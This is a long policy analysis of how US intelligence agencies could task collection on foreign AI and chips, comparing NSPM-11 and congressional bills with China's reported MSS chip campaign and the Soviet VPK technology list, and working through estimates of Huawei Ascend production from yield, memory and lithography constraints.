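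The change may be smaller than it looks, because Biden may have secretly given orders that resembled section 4(e). According to its public text, NSM-25 had a classified annex that covered ways to counter adversaries' use of AI.

NSPM-11 was also to have a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether the White House met that date. The annex would be the natural place to list and rank particular companies, so without it the DNI would have only the public paragraph to work from.

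That paragraph covers foreign uses of AI, foreign AI policies and the whole "AI technology stack", which the White House defines as everything from chips, servers and cloud services to data labelling, models, security measures and applications. The definition doesn't mention the machines that make chips, although a broad reading of "related infrastructure" could include them. NSM-25 had explicitly mentioned chip production.

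Section 4(e) is also ambiguous. Its list of subjects ends with "AI governance and policies that pose a threat" to American security and competitiveness. If "that pose a threat" applies only to governance and policies, the DNI must prioritise all foreign AI technology, including, for example, a translation app made in France. If it applies to the whole list, someone must decide that a technology is a threat before it qualifies, and that judgement is often what the customer wanted from the intelligence.

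The missing deadline seems less serious to me than it might to a critic of the memorandum, because learning about foreign AI is a permanent job. But neighbouring clauses gave officials 90 or 120 days to produce a computing roadmap, improve procurement and form partnerships. When the same staff have to do all of this, the task without a date is the easiest to postpone. Section 4(e) also doesn't rank the task against other subjects or specify which of them should lose collectors to it.

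Biden addressed NSM-25 to Commerce, among others. Trump addressed NSPM-11 to most of the relevant departments, including State, Treasury and Energy, but not to Commerce, despite its role in the chip controls. Section 4(e) provides for sharing findings with allies, through a strategy that the Secretary of State must write. It does not provide for sharing them with the licensing officials at Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, who must rely on the Action Plan's enforcement effort and on Congress.

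### What Congress has ordered

Congress passes an intelligence authorization act in most years, and can use it to demand strategies and reports. The 2026 version became law in December 2025 as part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Section 6623 gave the DNI 60 days, until mid-February 2026, to develop a strategy for coordinating foreign intelligence on critical and emerging technologies, from collection to distribution. The strategy also had to cover sharing intelligence with the departments responsible for export controls, among others. Congressional committees were to receive a copy within another 30 days. Congress did not require publication, so the public may never learn whether the strategy covers AI in much detail.

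The Act's other AI provisions concern protecting AI technologies and the government's own use of them. The National Security Agency must write guidance on defending AI technologies from theft by foreign states, and may work with companies that volunteer. The agencies must remove DeepSeek's application from their national security systems, with exceptions for research and national security purposes. Without those exceptions, the ban could have hindered the people assigned to study DeepSeek's model.

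Congress demanded far more on biotechnology in the same Act. Six agencies or their intelligence branches each had to appoint a senior official for it, and the DNI had to count the staff who worked on biotechnology threats. The DNI also had to write a strategy for closing gaps in what the agencies knew about Chinese investment in American biotechnology. Another section concerns a National Intelligence Estimate, the most formal kind of joint assessment, of China's advances in the field. No section title mentions a comparable estimate of Chinese AI. Legislators may have requested one in the classified papers that accompany the Act, but in public they treated biotechnology as a subject the agencies knew too little about and AI mainly as a technology to protect and adopt.

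The bills for 2027 go further on AI. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its version by 14 votes to 3 in May. The *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), from August, describes the contents. Section 709 would make the DNI analyse the risks of exporting AI technology at least 90 days before the Commerce Department grants a licence. Section 701 would create a three-year pilot programme for sharing intelligence and threat information with frontier AI developers. Another section would establish a counterintelligence office at the Commerce Department.

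If section 709 became law, it could influence tasking more than any of the White House documents. Each serious licence application would raise a question about a particular buyer, and it would already be clear who needed the answer and by when. But 90 days is a long wait for a seller whose product may be useful for only a few years, and the DNI's analysts could end up writing routine risk papers about harmless buyers. Much would depend on whether they could cover a class of similar exports in one analysis.

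Congress can also call something a "priority" without changing its rank in the NIPF. Section 607 of the Senate bill is titled "Countering hostile foreign cyber actors as a national intelligence priority", but according to the committee it requires a report from the DNI and the FBI director. The DNI would still decide whether to rank cyber actors higher.

The House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its own bill on 20 July, and its chairman, Crawford, said that it had "a particularly strong focus on the global AI race". Press accounts mostly describe measures to help the agencies use AI. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reported a large increase in funding to give collectors and cyber operators access to frontier models. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that the bill would also create a chief AI officer for all the agencies and clarify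 how they fund open-source intelligence. The open-source measure may be the most useful for tracking foreign labs, because much of the evidence about DeepSeek was public.

The administration requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program in 2027, but nearly all of the detail is classified, so outsiders can't use the budget to see which subjects are gaining priority.

### Turning section 4(e) into a requirement

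Suppose the DNI's staff want to act on section 4(e), and a Commerce official needs to know whether a particular foreign lab is about to make a much larger model. The official may have to decide whether to tighten a chip licence policy before that happens. A usable question would be "Is [company] preparing a training run larger than its last?"

Here, a "larger" training run means one that uses more compute, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations. The word could also refer to the number of weights, the cost or the size of the data centre, and an answer about one measure could be wrong about the others. The requirement should also include the analysts' best estimate of the previous run's compute and their uncertainty about it. Otherwise, two collectors could observe the same preparations and disagree about whether the new run was larger.

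The next step is to list indicators, along with the innocent or unrelated reasons why each might appear.

| Indicator | Other explanations | Likely collectors |
|---|---|---|
| The developer gathers more accelerators at one site than it used for its last run | It has more users to serve | Imagery analysts for the building and its power supply; human sources for the chips |
| Its engineers test software that keeps a larger group of chips working together | Ordinary research, or work for a customer | Open-source analysts reading papers and published code; human sources |
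| Its managers reserve a large block of chips for one training team | Many small experiments | Signals intelligence; human sources |
| It postpones a new site or rents its spare chips to others, which suggests that no larger run is coming | It has found a better site elsewhere | Open-source analysts; financial records |

An indicator is useful only if it would appear more often when the answer is yes than when the answer is no. Almost every growing AI company hires engineers, so an analyst learns very little from job advertisements in general, but more from one seeking someone to coordinate an unusually large training system. Likewise, the reserved block of chips is stronger evidence than the new building, because a company could need the building for several purposes. The reservation is harder to detect, though, since it may be recorded only in an internal message, while a satellite can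 photograph the building.

The list also shows how to divide the work. Open-source analysts should start, because their work costs little and they can often tell the others where to look. If a local planning document gives the address of a new site, the imagery analysts don't have to search a whole province for it. Officers who run agents can then ask what the company intends to do with the chips, the one thing neither of the other groups can see.

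The reporting threshold determines when a collector should interrupt somebody. For this question, a sensible threshold would require evidence from independent sources of both the developer's plans and its capacity. Two newspaper stories based on the same leak would count as one source. Evidence that the developer has cancelled or delayed the run should go to the official immediately, because collectors who think they were asked to find a large run may not report a cancellation.

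Finally, the requirement needs an expiry date, set shortly after the licence decision. If the developer releases the new model before then, the requirement ends early and testers take over. The official can renew it, but has to say what decision the answer would now inform. The 180-day limit on Priority 1 similarly forces a review at the top of the system, where officials are presumably more tempted to keep an old emergency as a priority.

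A badly written collection task might read: "Collect information on foreign AI technologies, across the technology stack, that threaten US competitiveness." This is nearly the wording of section 4(e), which is adequate as a president's direction to the DNI but too vague as an instruction to a collector. It doesn't tell a satellite operator which of a country's data centres to photograph. A linguist searching intercepts for AI terms would find thousands of messages, most from companies that sell chatbots to shops. An officer meeting an agent inside a lab would have no reason to ask about the training schedule rather than the chief executive's opinion of American rivals, which the agent could provide much more easily.

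The reports in this example would carry the right NIPF code and go into the shared library, where the DNI's staff use them to judge how well the agencies are responding. Hundreds of reports on foreign AI would look like a strong response, even if the Commerce official couldn't learn from any of them whether the run was coming. I don't know how far the staff look beyond the number of reports, because those evaluations are secret. With a narrow question, they can at least check whether somebody answered it.

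Even the better version could miss the next DeepSeek, because it names only one developer. A separate requirement for open-source analysts to identify unlisted labs approaching the frontier would reduce that risk. The question is also based on the assumption that more computing is the development to worry about, so if a lab built a much better model with a smaller run, the correct answer would be a misleading "no". The official should hear about this limitation from the analysts before relying on the answer, and may want a second question about the model's expected abilities.

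### Trade secrets and American companies

American labs would value information about a foreign competitor's next model, but US agencies may not use signals intelligence to give American companies a competitive advantage. President Obama wrote this ban into PPD-28, the directive dropped from the NIPF rules in 2021, when he issued it in January 2014, and President Biden repeated it in Executive Order 14086 of October 2022. Agencies may use signals intelligence to collect foreign companies' trade secrets and private commercial information only to protect the national security of the United States or its partners and allies. Obama's directive added that identifying violations of trade rules or sanctions does not count as competitive advantage, so the ban does not rule out intercepting a chip smuggler's messages. Both documents cover signals intelligence and do not by themselves determine what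 a human agent may collect.

The requirement about the training run seems to pass this test, because the customer is an official with a licensing decision to make. The requirement would fail if somebody passed the answer to an American lab to help it launch a product sooner. The same facts could serve either purpose, so the agency has to control who receives the report and why, as well as what the collectors gather.

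Section 4(e) makes the line harder to draw because it includes threats to "strategic competitiveness", and in AI the country's competitive position is largely that of a few companies. The Senate's proposed pilot programme for frontier developers raises a similar difficulty. Warning a lab that a foreign state is trying to steal its weights protects national security, but it may also reveal what that state's own labs lack. It would help to offer the same warning to every lab facing the same threat and to leave out details that a company could use to plan its products, although some of those details will be hard to remove without making the warning useless.

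Different rules apply when an intelligence officer wants information from an American company. Under Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, a company incorporated in the United States generally has the protections of a "US person", and agencies can collect information about it only under procedures approved by the Attorney General. The order permits collection with consent, so it does not forbid an officer from asking Nvidia's engineers about Nvidia's chips. But the officer has to work out which procedures apply and get internal approvals, a burden criticized in The Cipher Brief.

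The case for loosening these restrictions is that American companies often already know what intelligence officers want to find out, as Nvidia did about the A800 and OpenAI did about its lead. Cloud companies and AI labs may see signs of foreign activity well before a government does. An officer who needs weeks of approvals to talk to a company will tend to give up and rely on the classified files. The restrictions also favour large companies with lawyers and security-cleared staff over a startup that has just hired two people from the foreign lab the officer is studying.

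Congress has begun to make such contact easier without changing the basic rules. The Senate Intelligence Committee has proposed a fellowship that would place intelligence employees in technology companies and then return them to their agencies. An employee who had spent a year helping to run a large computing cluster would write much better questions about such clusters.

The argument against loosening begins with the concern that companies may not feel free to refuse. The federal government buys AI services, grants export licences and investigates AI firms. Under section 3(b) of NSPM-11, agencies must also cancel contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, one of which is "deep, proactive partnerships with industry". I doubt the memorandum was meant to punish a company for declining an interview with the CIA, but a cautious general counsel might still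 advise accepting to avoid the risk.

AI companies also hold a lot of private information, including what millions of Americans type into chatbots about their health, work and politics. An intelligence officer who first asks how a foreign lab uses a company's service may soon want the account records, and an informal arrangement would make it easier for the company to hand them over without a court order. Foreign customers would have reason to leave if they believed that American AI companies routinely answered questions from intelligence services. The companies' answers may also be self-serving. A lab that wants tighter chip controls has an incentive to say its Chinese competitors are close behind, while a chip seller has an incentive to say Chinese chips are nearly good enough.

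The same Senate bill would bar the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office from collecting information on US persons, and would narrow the legal definition of "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Neither change is aimed at AI, but the narrower definition could make agencies more wary of studying American labs. Analysts need to know how advanced those labs are to measure how far behind a foreign lab is.

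I think the case for loosening the rules is good for technical questions but poor for customer records. Agencies could let officers identify themselves and ask any company's engineers how a technology works or what they think of a foreign competitor, without a long approval process, as long as they kept a record for the congressional committees. Requests for information about users should stay under the existing rules.

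## What China and other governments task their services to collect

Foreign officials say that one current job of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, is to help Chinese companies get AI chips. American agencies may not use intercepted trade secrets to help an American company beat a foreign competitor, but the MSS seems to have no such rule.

### The reported chip campaign

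The fullest account is a New York Times report of November 2026 by Buckley and Barnes. Serving and former officials from the United States, Europe and Asian countries other than China told them that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had set up a working team that reports directly to him. The team's assignment is "counter-blockade" work, which means overcoming US and allied export controls. It helps Chinese companies acquire advanced chips and smuggle them into China, and collects intelligence on the semiconductor industry and its supply chains. The officials said the campaign has been running for at least two years.

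All of these officials spoke anonymously. They came from three continents, but allied services share reports, so several of them may have been repeating one original source. They also spoke in the month when Washington announced its new licence rule for overseas data centres, which gave anyone who favoured tighter controls a reason to talk. The account may well still be true, because China badly wants the chips and it would be odd if its largest spy agency had no part in getting them.

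Chen's public articles have a slightly different focus. In April 2026 he wrote in Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, that China must wage six struggles, against subversion, hegemony, separatism, terrorism, espionage and blockade. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) summarises the threat behind the struggle against blockade as the technology contest between great powers. Buckley and Barnes read the article as unveiling the ministry's new mission. They quote Chen's call to advance AI, to tackle "chokehold" technologies that foreign governments can cut off, and to solve the problem of technologies that China can't get by asking, buying or pleading.

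Huazhong University of Science and Technology reprinted the whole article in a collection of study texts, *理论学习参考* (2026). In the sentence that Buckley and Barnes quote from, Chen also asks for more original research, special protection for China's most important technologies, and early warning when foreigners try to steal them. He doesn't mention collecting intelligence abroad or acquiring chips. The collection also includes Xi Jinping's 2016 remark that money cannot buy core technologies and that China has to develop them itself. Chen seems to echo this argument for domestic research over smuggling.

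Alex Joske, who studies the Chinese security services at the consultancy Garnaut Global, told the reporters that Chen was telling his officers to find more ways to wage the struggle. Joske may be right, since a spy agency doesn't design chips and its minister must have some other contribution in mind. Chen would be unlikely to announce a smuggling operation in a party journal. But he would probably have written much the same article even if there were no campaign, so it adds little to what the anonymous officials say.

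The ministry had made similar statements before 2026. *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, which Chen wrote about two years before his April 2026 article, called for technological self-reliance and better ways to counter sanctions. The ministry also claimed in 2024 that its officers were succeeding against Western attempts to keep China at the low end of technology. If the officials have the dates right, the campaign was under way well before Chen's 2026 article.

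China denies spying, but its published denials concern a different allegation. US officials suspect a businesswoman, Alice Huang, of working with Chinese intelligence to spy on Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Xinhua's *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman called that claim groundless and a smear on 9 November. The New Indian Express' *China says US using spy claims to justify technology 'blockade'* (2026) reports that three days later Beijing accused Washington of using spying claims as a pretext for a technological "blockade". Neither statement can be a reply to the account of Chen's working team, which came out after 20 November, judging by the summary in Business Standard's *China's intelligence arm ran campaign to acquire advanced AI chips*.

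### The ministry's other questions

Chen's writing is better evidence of what worries the ministry than of how it gets chips. In September 2026 he named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, two American AI models, as examples of new cybersecurity threats. In the April article he described how the United States, Israel and Iran had used AI in their war, from merging intelligence to recognising targets. Since he names individual foreign models, he presumably has staff trying to find out what those models can do. That would be the Chinese counterpart of Trump's instruction to study foreign AI.

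China's services probably also collect information on American policy. Knowing what Washington will license next year could be more useful to a Chinese buyer than a technical drawing. Nigel Inkster, a former director of operations at the British foreign intelligence service MI6, told Mint that Jensen Huang would have been a target because he was close to Trump and could influence decisions on chip exports. Inkster added that nobody had offered solid evidence either way about Alice Huang, but his point about Jensen Huang doesn't depend on her case.

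The ministry also has a defensive job, which it discusses openly. Eight days after Chen's article appeared, it publicised several cases in which insiders had leaked Chinese semiconductor technology or other industrial secrets, according to the Global Times' *Chinese state security authorities warn of industrial chain risks* (2026). Chen also wants China to improve its own export controls and security reviews. The two governments are to some extent worried about the same thing, and each describes its own work as protection.

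The Central Science and Technology Commission ranks above the ministries and can direct laboratories and companies that otherwise answer to different bosses. Xi created the commission, a party body, in 2023, a few months after the first American chip controls. Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the party's top committee, leads it. Buckley and Barnes describe it as the coordinator of the wider push to overcome Western technology restrictions, which includes the ministry's campaign. The commission's plans and budget are secret.

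Public evidence doesn't show that the commission turns industry's needs into instructions for spies, though it would be a natural place for that to happen. Chinese leaders evidently listen to technical people. At a meeting on basic research that Ding chaired on 30 April 2026, Xi heard from, among others, a professor at an AI laboratory and the chief scientist of a superconductor company. The official report covers funding, training and international cooperation and, as one would expect of a published report, doesn't mention intelligence.

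In a passage on strategic research in his April article, Chen also asks for a better system for devising questions, taking them on and closing them out, along with long-term tracking of important fields. That sounds much like a requirements process, but he was writing about analysts and think tanks and may not have meant collectors.

### Open and disguised collection

Chinese agencies have collected foreign technology for decades, both openly and illicitly, and much of what they want is legally available. A scientist can legally read a foreign paper, fund a joint project or invest in a startup, and an intelligence service can use the same channels while hiding its involvement. Joske says the Ministry of State Security is comfortable using businesses as cover and using people who don't know they are working for it.

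In September 2026, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that a Chinese research institute with links to the MSS had drawn British scientists into research that improved the ministry's technical means of espionage. According to Mint, the institute funded work on AI, and more than 100 academics may have helped unwittingly. If MI5 is right, the ministry wanted the research for its own use, so it could set the requirements and judge the results without going through an industrial ministry.

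The warning also gives some idea of what the British want to know. To issue it, MI5 had to establish who was behind the institute, which it couldn't learn from the published research. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have good reason to ask similar counterintelligence questions because they are home to important parts of the chip industry. Their governments probably gain less from stealing chip secrets than from knowing who is approaching their engineers. Japan, which supplies chipmakers with materials and equipment, is in a similar position.

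Some of what the MSS collects doesn't answer a precise question. Mint describes an American case in which the ministry gave a man living in Oregon the broad task of recruiting US Navy employees. According to the indictment, his wife photographed the names of recent recruits inside a recruiting station in California, and the pictures went to the ministry. The man and an associate have pleaded guilty. The case has nothing to do with AI, but its tasking is described in court papers, unlike that of the chip campaign.

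One European agency estimates that about 600,000 people work on intelligence and security for the Chinese state. This is a poor measure of technology collection, because it includes security work and the Ministry of State Security itself puts protecting party rule first.

### The Soviet shopping list

Neither Chen nor the anonymous officials explain how a chip engineer's needs would reach an MSS officer. The Soviet Union's method is much better known, because Western governments obtained details of it, which the United States published in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). People often attribute this paper to the CIA, probably correctly. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, wrote in a covering note, filed as *LETTER TO (SANITIZED) FROM ROBERT M. GATES*, that the paper didn't identify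 its authors but that the recipient might recognise the graphics and style.

The process began when weapon designers in twelve industries asked for particular Western documents or equipment. Their requests went to the Military Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials), whose members were mostly the ministers in charge of those industries. The VPK turned the requests into a list of requirements with priorities and spending limits, then divided the list among the KGB, the military intelligence service GRU, at least four other Soviet agencies and the East European services. About half a billion roubles a year was available to buy the goods, a sum the paper equates to $1.4 billion at 1980 purchasing power.

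A separate body, the State Committee for Science and Technology, processed the collected material. A declassified account in the National Archives describes its technical centre as the clearing house for the collectors' material and the industries' requests. The committee also managed legal purchases. The CIA's *SOVIET ACQUISITIONS OF WESTERN TECHNOLOGY AND ITS NATIONAL SECURITY IMPLICATIONS* (1982) adds that the committee turned to the intelligence services when open or legal means failed. Each year the ministries evaluated what they had received, and the VPK sent the totals to the party leadership, with copies to the collectors' headquarters.

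The entries were very specific. One from the mid-1970s was a request for technical documents, dated no earlier than 1974, on three models of IBM's 370 mainframe. It listed the Ministry of the Radio Industry as the customer, the KGB as the collector and IBM as the source. Another, which the VPK marked as most critical, was for components for the computer memory of a cruise missile. In the early 1980s the electronics ministry wanted a memory-chip tester made by the American company Fairchild. Soviet collectors obtained one and engineers copied its design, saving several hundred man-years of work.

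The VPK issued between 3,000 and 5,000 new, amended or renewed requirements a year. In the early 1980s it assigned more than 3,500 annually, and collectors fully or partly satisfied about a third of them, or nearly 1,200. The paper also gives 3,500 as the total number of requirements that collectors fully satisfied from 1976 to 1980, or about 700 a year. This earlier rate is lower because it excludes partial answers and because collection later increased.

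Material that satisfied a collection requirement was not always useful. Soviet collectors brought in about 100,000 documents and 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of equipment a year. Military researchers used about a fifth of the documents and roughly half of the equipment. The Soviets rated only 5 to 10 percent of the satisfied requirements, or about 35 to 70 a year, as most significant for military research.

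The KGB, the GRU and their East European partners satisfied 60 to 70 percent of all the requirements that collectors fully met, and about 90 percent of the most significant ones. The State Committee and its associates did well on ordinary requirements but supplied only about 5 percent of the important items. These shares don't show that secret collection is simply better, because the intelligence services were given the jobs that open methods couldn't do. About three-quarters of the most significant material was probably classified, export-controlled or otherwise restricted.

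An adversary obtained these Soviet figures and published them while arguing for stricter export controls. Soviet managers also tended to exaggerate how much money the stolen technology had saved, although the American authors thought the estimates conservative. The entries and procedures are probably more reliable than the totals.

### What engineers put on a list, and what they leave off

A list written by engineers solves several problems that American collectors have with AI. The engineers who need the information write the requests, so collectors don't have to guess what they meant. A KGB officer could look for the right IBM manual without understanding mainframes, and a linguist today could spot the name of a banned accelerator if an engineer had written it down. Collectors can judge from the spending limit how hard to try. The customer also grades the results, so useless reports are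 counted as failures, at least if the ministry is honest.

The Soviet Union could benefit greatly from collecting Western technology. Soviet aviation and radar engineers estimated that American documents on the F-18 fighter's radar had saved them about five years of development. Western material also led the Soviets to start several hundred new research projects a year on subjects they hadn't been considering.

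But an engineer can only ask for something he has heard of. By the time a Soviet designer knew enough about an IBM computer to specify the model numbers, IBM was already selling it and working on the next one. The American paper concluded that the Soviet Union had to follow the West's technical direction and would fall behind whenever the flow of material slowed. Collecting everything on the list would not have revealed that a competitor was about to do something new. If a Chinese engineer had been asked in 2022 to list what he needed from America, he would have written down chips, and might not have thought to ask what OpenAI was about to release.

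Copying also got harder as chips improved. Soviet engineers copied Intel's 8080A processor so closely that they kept part of its number. The 1985 paper predicted that copying later circuits would take much more time and more sophisticated Western equipment, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and master the manufacturing steps. An AI accelerator has tens of billions of transistors, and a foundry couldn't learn just from having one how to print it or how to get enough working chips from each wafer. The people who run the production line have that knowledge, but most VPK requirements were for hardware alone.

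The Soviet Union had trouble with imported equipment even when it was bought legally. CIA's *LONGER LEADTIMES* describes how officials kept production managers from talking to foreign suppliers, so factories often installed machines wrongly. Defence projects usually got special treatment and avoided the worst delays. A service that steals a machine can't ask the manufacturer for help either, and buying the machine doesn't by itself provide that advice.

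Keeping the list was also a risk, because it recorded what Soviet industry could not make, how badly each ministry wanted it and who was supposed to get it. Once Western governments had the list, they could see which technologies to guard first. If Chen's team keeps such a list, a foreign service that obtained it would learn more about China's chip industry than from months of satellite photographs.

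The VPK list is the wrong comparison for the Chinese campaign in one important way, because the commission mainly wanted single examples to study and copy, while a Chinese AI company needs thousands of accelerators to train a large model. The Soviet Union had a second programme to meet this kind of need, in which the foreign trade ministry and the intelligence services diverted Western machines for direct use in factories. Between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, the Soviets acquired more than 2,500 pieces of equipment for making microelectronics. Helping companies smuggle chips resembles that second programme, while collecting on supply chains could support either copying or direct use. The two Soviet programmes sometimes sought the same goods and used the same officers, so the line between spying and procurement was blurred there too.

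The table compares the Soviet and Chinese arrangements with the American one.

| | Soviet VPK programme, around 1980 | Chinese chip campaign, as foreign officials describe it | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | Weapon designers ask; the VPK approves | Chen's team has the general assignment; the officials don't say who writes the individual questions | The President sets the top priorities; the Director of National Intelligence ranks topics at the request of departments and agencies |
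| Who receives the answer | Design bureaus and factories | Companies get help with chips; the officials don't say who reads the supply-chain intelligence | Government officials |
| May companies benefit | Yes, state industry was the intended user | Yes | Not competitively, at least from signals intelligence |

The American rule has a drawback, although a smaller one than it may seem, because it limits who may profit from the intelligence but still lets engineers help decide what to collect. Officials who drafted the first chip controls needed to know how quickly Nvidia could alter a chip, and a chip designer filling in a VPK-style request form might have raised the point in time. An agency could ask engineers what it should find out about a Chinese foundry and still send the resulting report only to the Commerce Department.

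An American engineer might resent this, since he would be giving advice and getting nothing back. He might also steer the questions towards his employer's competitors. Asking engineers from several companies, and some who have left the industry, would help with that bias. Soviet designers, by contrast, had an incentive to take part because they got whatever the spies brought home, and their list grew by about 15 percent a year.

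## Estimating a country's capacity to make AI chips

American licensing officials want to know how many AI accelerators China can make, because the fewer it can make, the more it needs foreign ones, whether licensed or smuggled. Huawei designs China's leading accelerators, the Ascend series, and relies mainly on SMIC to make them. Outsiders have no trustworthy count of what the two companies produce, so analysts have to estimate production from its inputs.

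### Working the estimate

A foundry prints the same rectangular circuit many times on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then cuts the rectangles apart. Each one is a die. The number of whole dies on a wafer is roughly

πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The die in Huawei's Ascend 910B measures about 665 square millimetres, and a standard wafer is 300 millimetres across. Dividing the wafer's area by the die's gives 106, and the formula then subtracts about 26 for the incomplete rectangles around the edge. That leaves 80, the figure CSIS also uses.

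Many of those 80 dies won't work, and the share that do is called the yield. Suppose a foundry starts 10,000 wafers a month for this die and gets a yield of 40 percent. It prints 800,000 dies, of which 320,000 work. Huawei's better chip, the 910C, contains two of them, so there are enough for 160,000 chips a month. But each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and if the country can obtain only enough for 60,000 chips a month, the other good dies go into storage.

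| Yield | Chips a month with plentiful memory | Chips a month with memory for 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 120,000 | 60,000 |
| 40% | 160,000 | 60,000 |
| 50% | 200,000 | 60,000 |

Analysts should work out which input is scarcest before they ask collectors for anything. If memory is plentiful, an agent who can establish the yield removes an uncertainty of 80,000 chips a month, or nearly a million a year. If memory is short, the yield affects output only when it falls below 15 percent, so the agent's information would not improve the estimate.

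Some chips also fail during packaging, when a factory joins the dies and memory into one unit. Industry sources told CSIS in early 2025 that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived this step. Because these failures come at the end of production, they reduce output whether dies or memory are scarce. If a country has enough memory for 60,000 chips a month, it gets only 45,000 working ones, assuming that the memory in a failed package is lost too. Raising packaging survival to 85 percent would add 6,000 chips a month. Raising the die yield from 30 to 50 percent would add none, because memory is the scarce input in this example.

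Timing causes errors as well. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs around eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, against about three at TSMC for similar technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Much of what SMIC starts in the summer therefore counts towards the following year's output. Forecasters also tend to quote capacity as of December, which for a growing factory is higher than its capacity earlier in the year. When Epoch AI allowed for both effects, using a five-month delay, its estimate of the chips Huawei could build with Chinese HBM in 2026 fell by three quarters.

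### Lithography machines and the people who repair them

Chinese foundries lack EUV machines, so they print their best chips with immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, which shines light through a thin film of water between the lens and the wafer. They have to expose the same layer of the chip several times to print the finest patterns.

To estimate capacity, an analyst therefore needs to know the process and the machines' repair record as well as the number of machines. For example, a machine that makes 200 wafer exposures an hour and runs for 500 hours a month (these figures are invented) can handle 2,500 wafers a month if the process needs 40 exposures per wafer. It can handle only 2,000 if the process needs 50, or if breakdowns cut the running time to 400 hours.

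Sales and customs records are the easiest evidence to get. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China's share of ASML's sales of deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024. But buyers order machines they can't use yet when they expect a ban, and some equipment may reach China through third countries without appearing in the exporter's figures for China.

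At the end of 2024, CSIS heard from industry sources that SMIC had enough lithography equipment for 85,000 wafers a month at its two most advanced plants, and SMIC had planned to split production evenly between them. Only one of the plants made 7-nanometre chips, and it was producing about 20,000 wafers a month. That plant lacked American tools for etching, thin-film deposition and inspection. An analyst who counted only lithography machines would have estimated 7-nanometre production at about twice the real figure.

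According to the same sources, SMIC then got the missing tools by taking over equipment that Huawei's plant in Dongguan and two other Chinese chipmakers had bought legally. The two chipmakers had assured American suppliers that they would make only older kinds of chips, and had denied any affiliation with Huawei. The transfers left no customs record because the tools were already in China, but a visiting repair engineer might have noticed that a machine was missing.

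Repair and maintenance are good subjects for intelligence collection because chipmaking machines constantly need spare parts, software updates and skilled technicians, and each of these leaves a trail of orders, travel or job advertisements. Official inspections are a poor substitute. The House Select Committee on the CCP quotes a letter from members of Congress complaining that American officials need China's permission for a visit, may wait months for it, and are escorted when they go.

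Evidence from maintenance can also mislead, because a large order for parts may mean heavy use or just stockpiling. Once a machine has been modified, its model number no longer indicates what it can do. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese plants were upgrading older ASML machines with second-hand components and help from outside engineers, well enough to sustain 7-nanometre production.

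China has also begun to build its own immersion machines. The manufacturer is Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company with no website, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). The company plans to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. Reuters checked corporate and recruitment records and found that it shares a Shanghai address with Yuliangsheng, a startup that had been testing a prototype. The shared address supports an anonymous source's claim that the two teams had merged, but it is not evidence of how well the machines work. The source said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. Collectors should find out whether any customer relies on one of the Chinese machines for daily production, since that would show how much harm a Western ban on repairs could still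 do.

### Wafers and yield

A satellite photograph of a chip plant gives only a rough upper limit on its AI chip output, because it doesn't show what the plant makes. SMIC uses the same advanced lines to make Huawei's AI chips, phone processors and chips for Huawei's competitors. One competitor, Cambricon, aims to make half a million AI chips in 2026, according to *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* (Tom's Hardware), so counting only Huawei's chips would underestimate China's total.

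Tenders and job advertisements can reveal a chipmaker's expansion before the new building is finished, though companies also advertise for projects that are later delayed. How a chipmaker divides its wafers among customers is harder to observe, and finding out probably requires a human source or access to internal messages.

Yield is secret too, and sources define it differently. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported a yield of roughly 40 percent for Huawei's AI chips at SMIC. Industry sources told CSIS that the true figure was still 20 percent. CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources had counted dies that worked at reduced performance, for which Huawei had few buyers.

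Phone chips from the same foundry provide a rough test of the two yield figures. Defects land roughly at random, so the chance that a die has none falls exponentially as its area grows. Epoch AI gives the area of Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor as 137 square millimetres. If 70 percent of those work, the same density of defects would leave about 18 percent of the 665-square-millimetre dies intact. For 40 percent of the large dies to work, SMIC would need a phone-chip yield of about 83 percent. CSIS heard that the phone-chip yield was between 50 and 70 percent, which favours the lower figure for early 2025. Real defects tend to cluster, which raises the yield of large dies, so the test can't rule out a yield between the two figures.

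Huawei's design choices also suggest that yields are low. Its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the 910C has two of 665. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to improve the yield. At the defect density that leaves 20 percent of the larger dies usable, about 38 percent of the smaller ones would be usable. A wafer holds 143 of the smaller dies, so SMIC would get around 54 good ones per wafer instead of 16. Anyone who can open the chip and measure the dies can make this inference, although Huawei could have had other reasons for the change.

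### Memory, packaging and imported parts

Memory appears to be the scarcest input for Huawei. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a September 2025 report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at the consultancy SemiAnalysis, argued that SMIC could make far more dies than Huawei had memory for. It noted that in trade talks Beijing had asked Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but not to restore access to TSMC or to lithography machines. This suggests that China is short of HBM, though Beijing may have left out the other requests because it expected Washington to refuse them.

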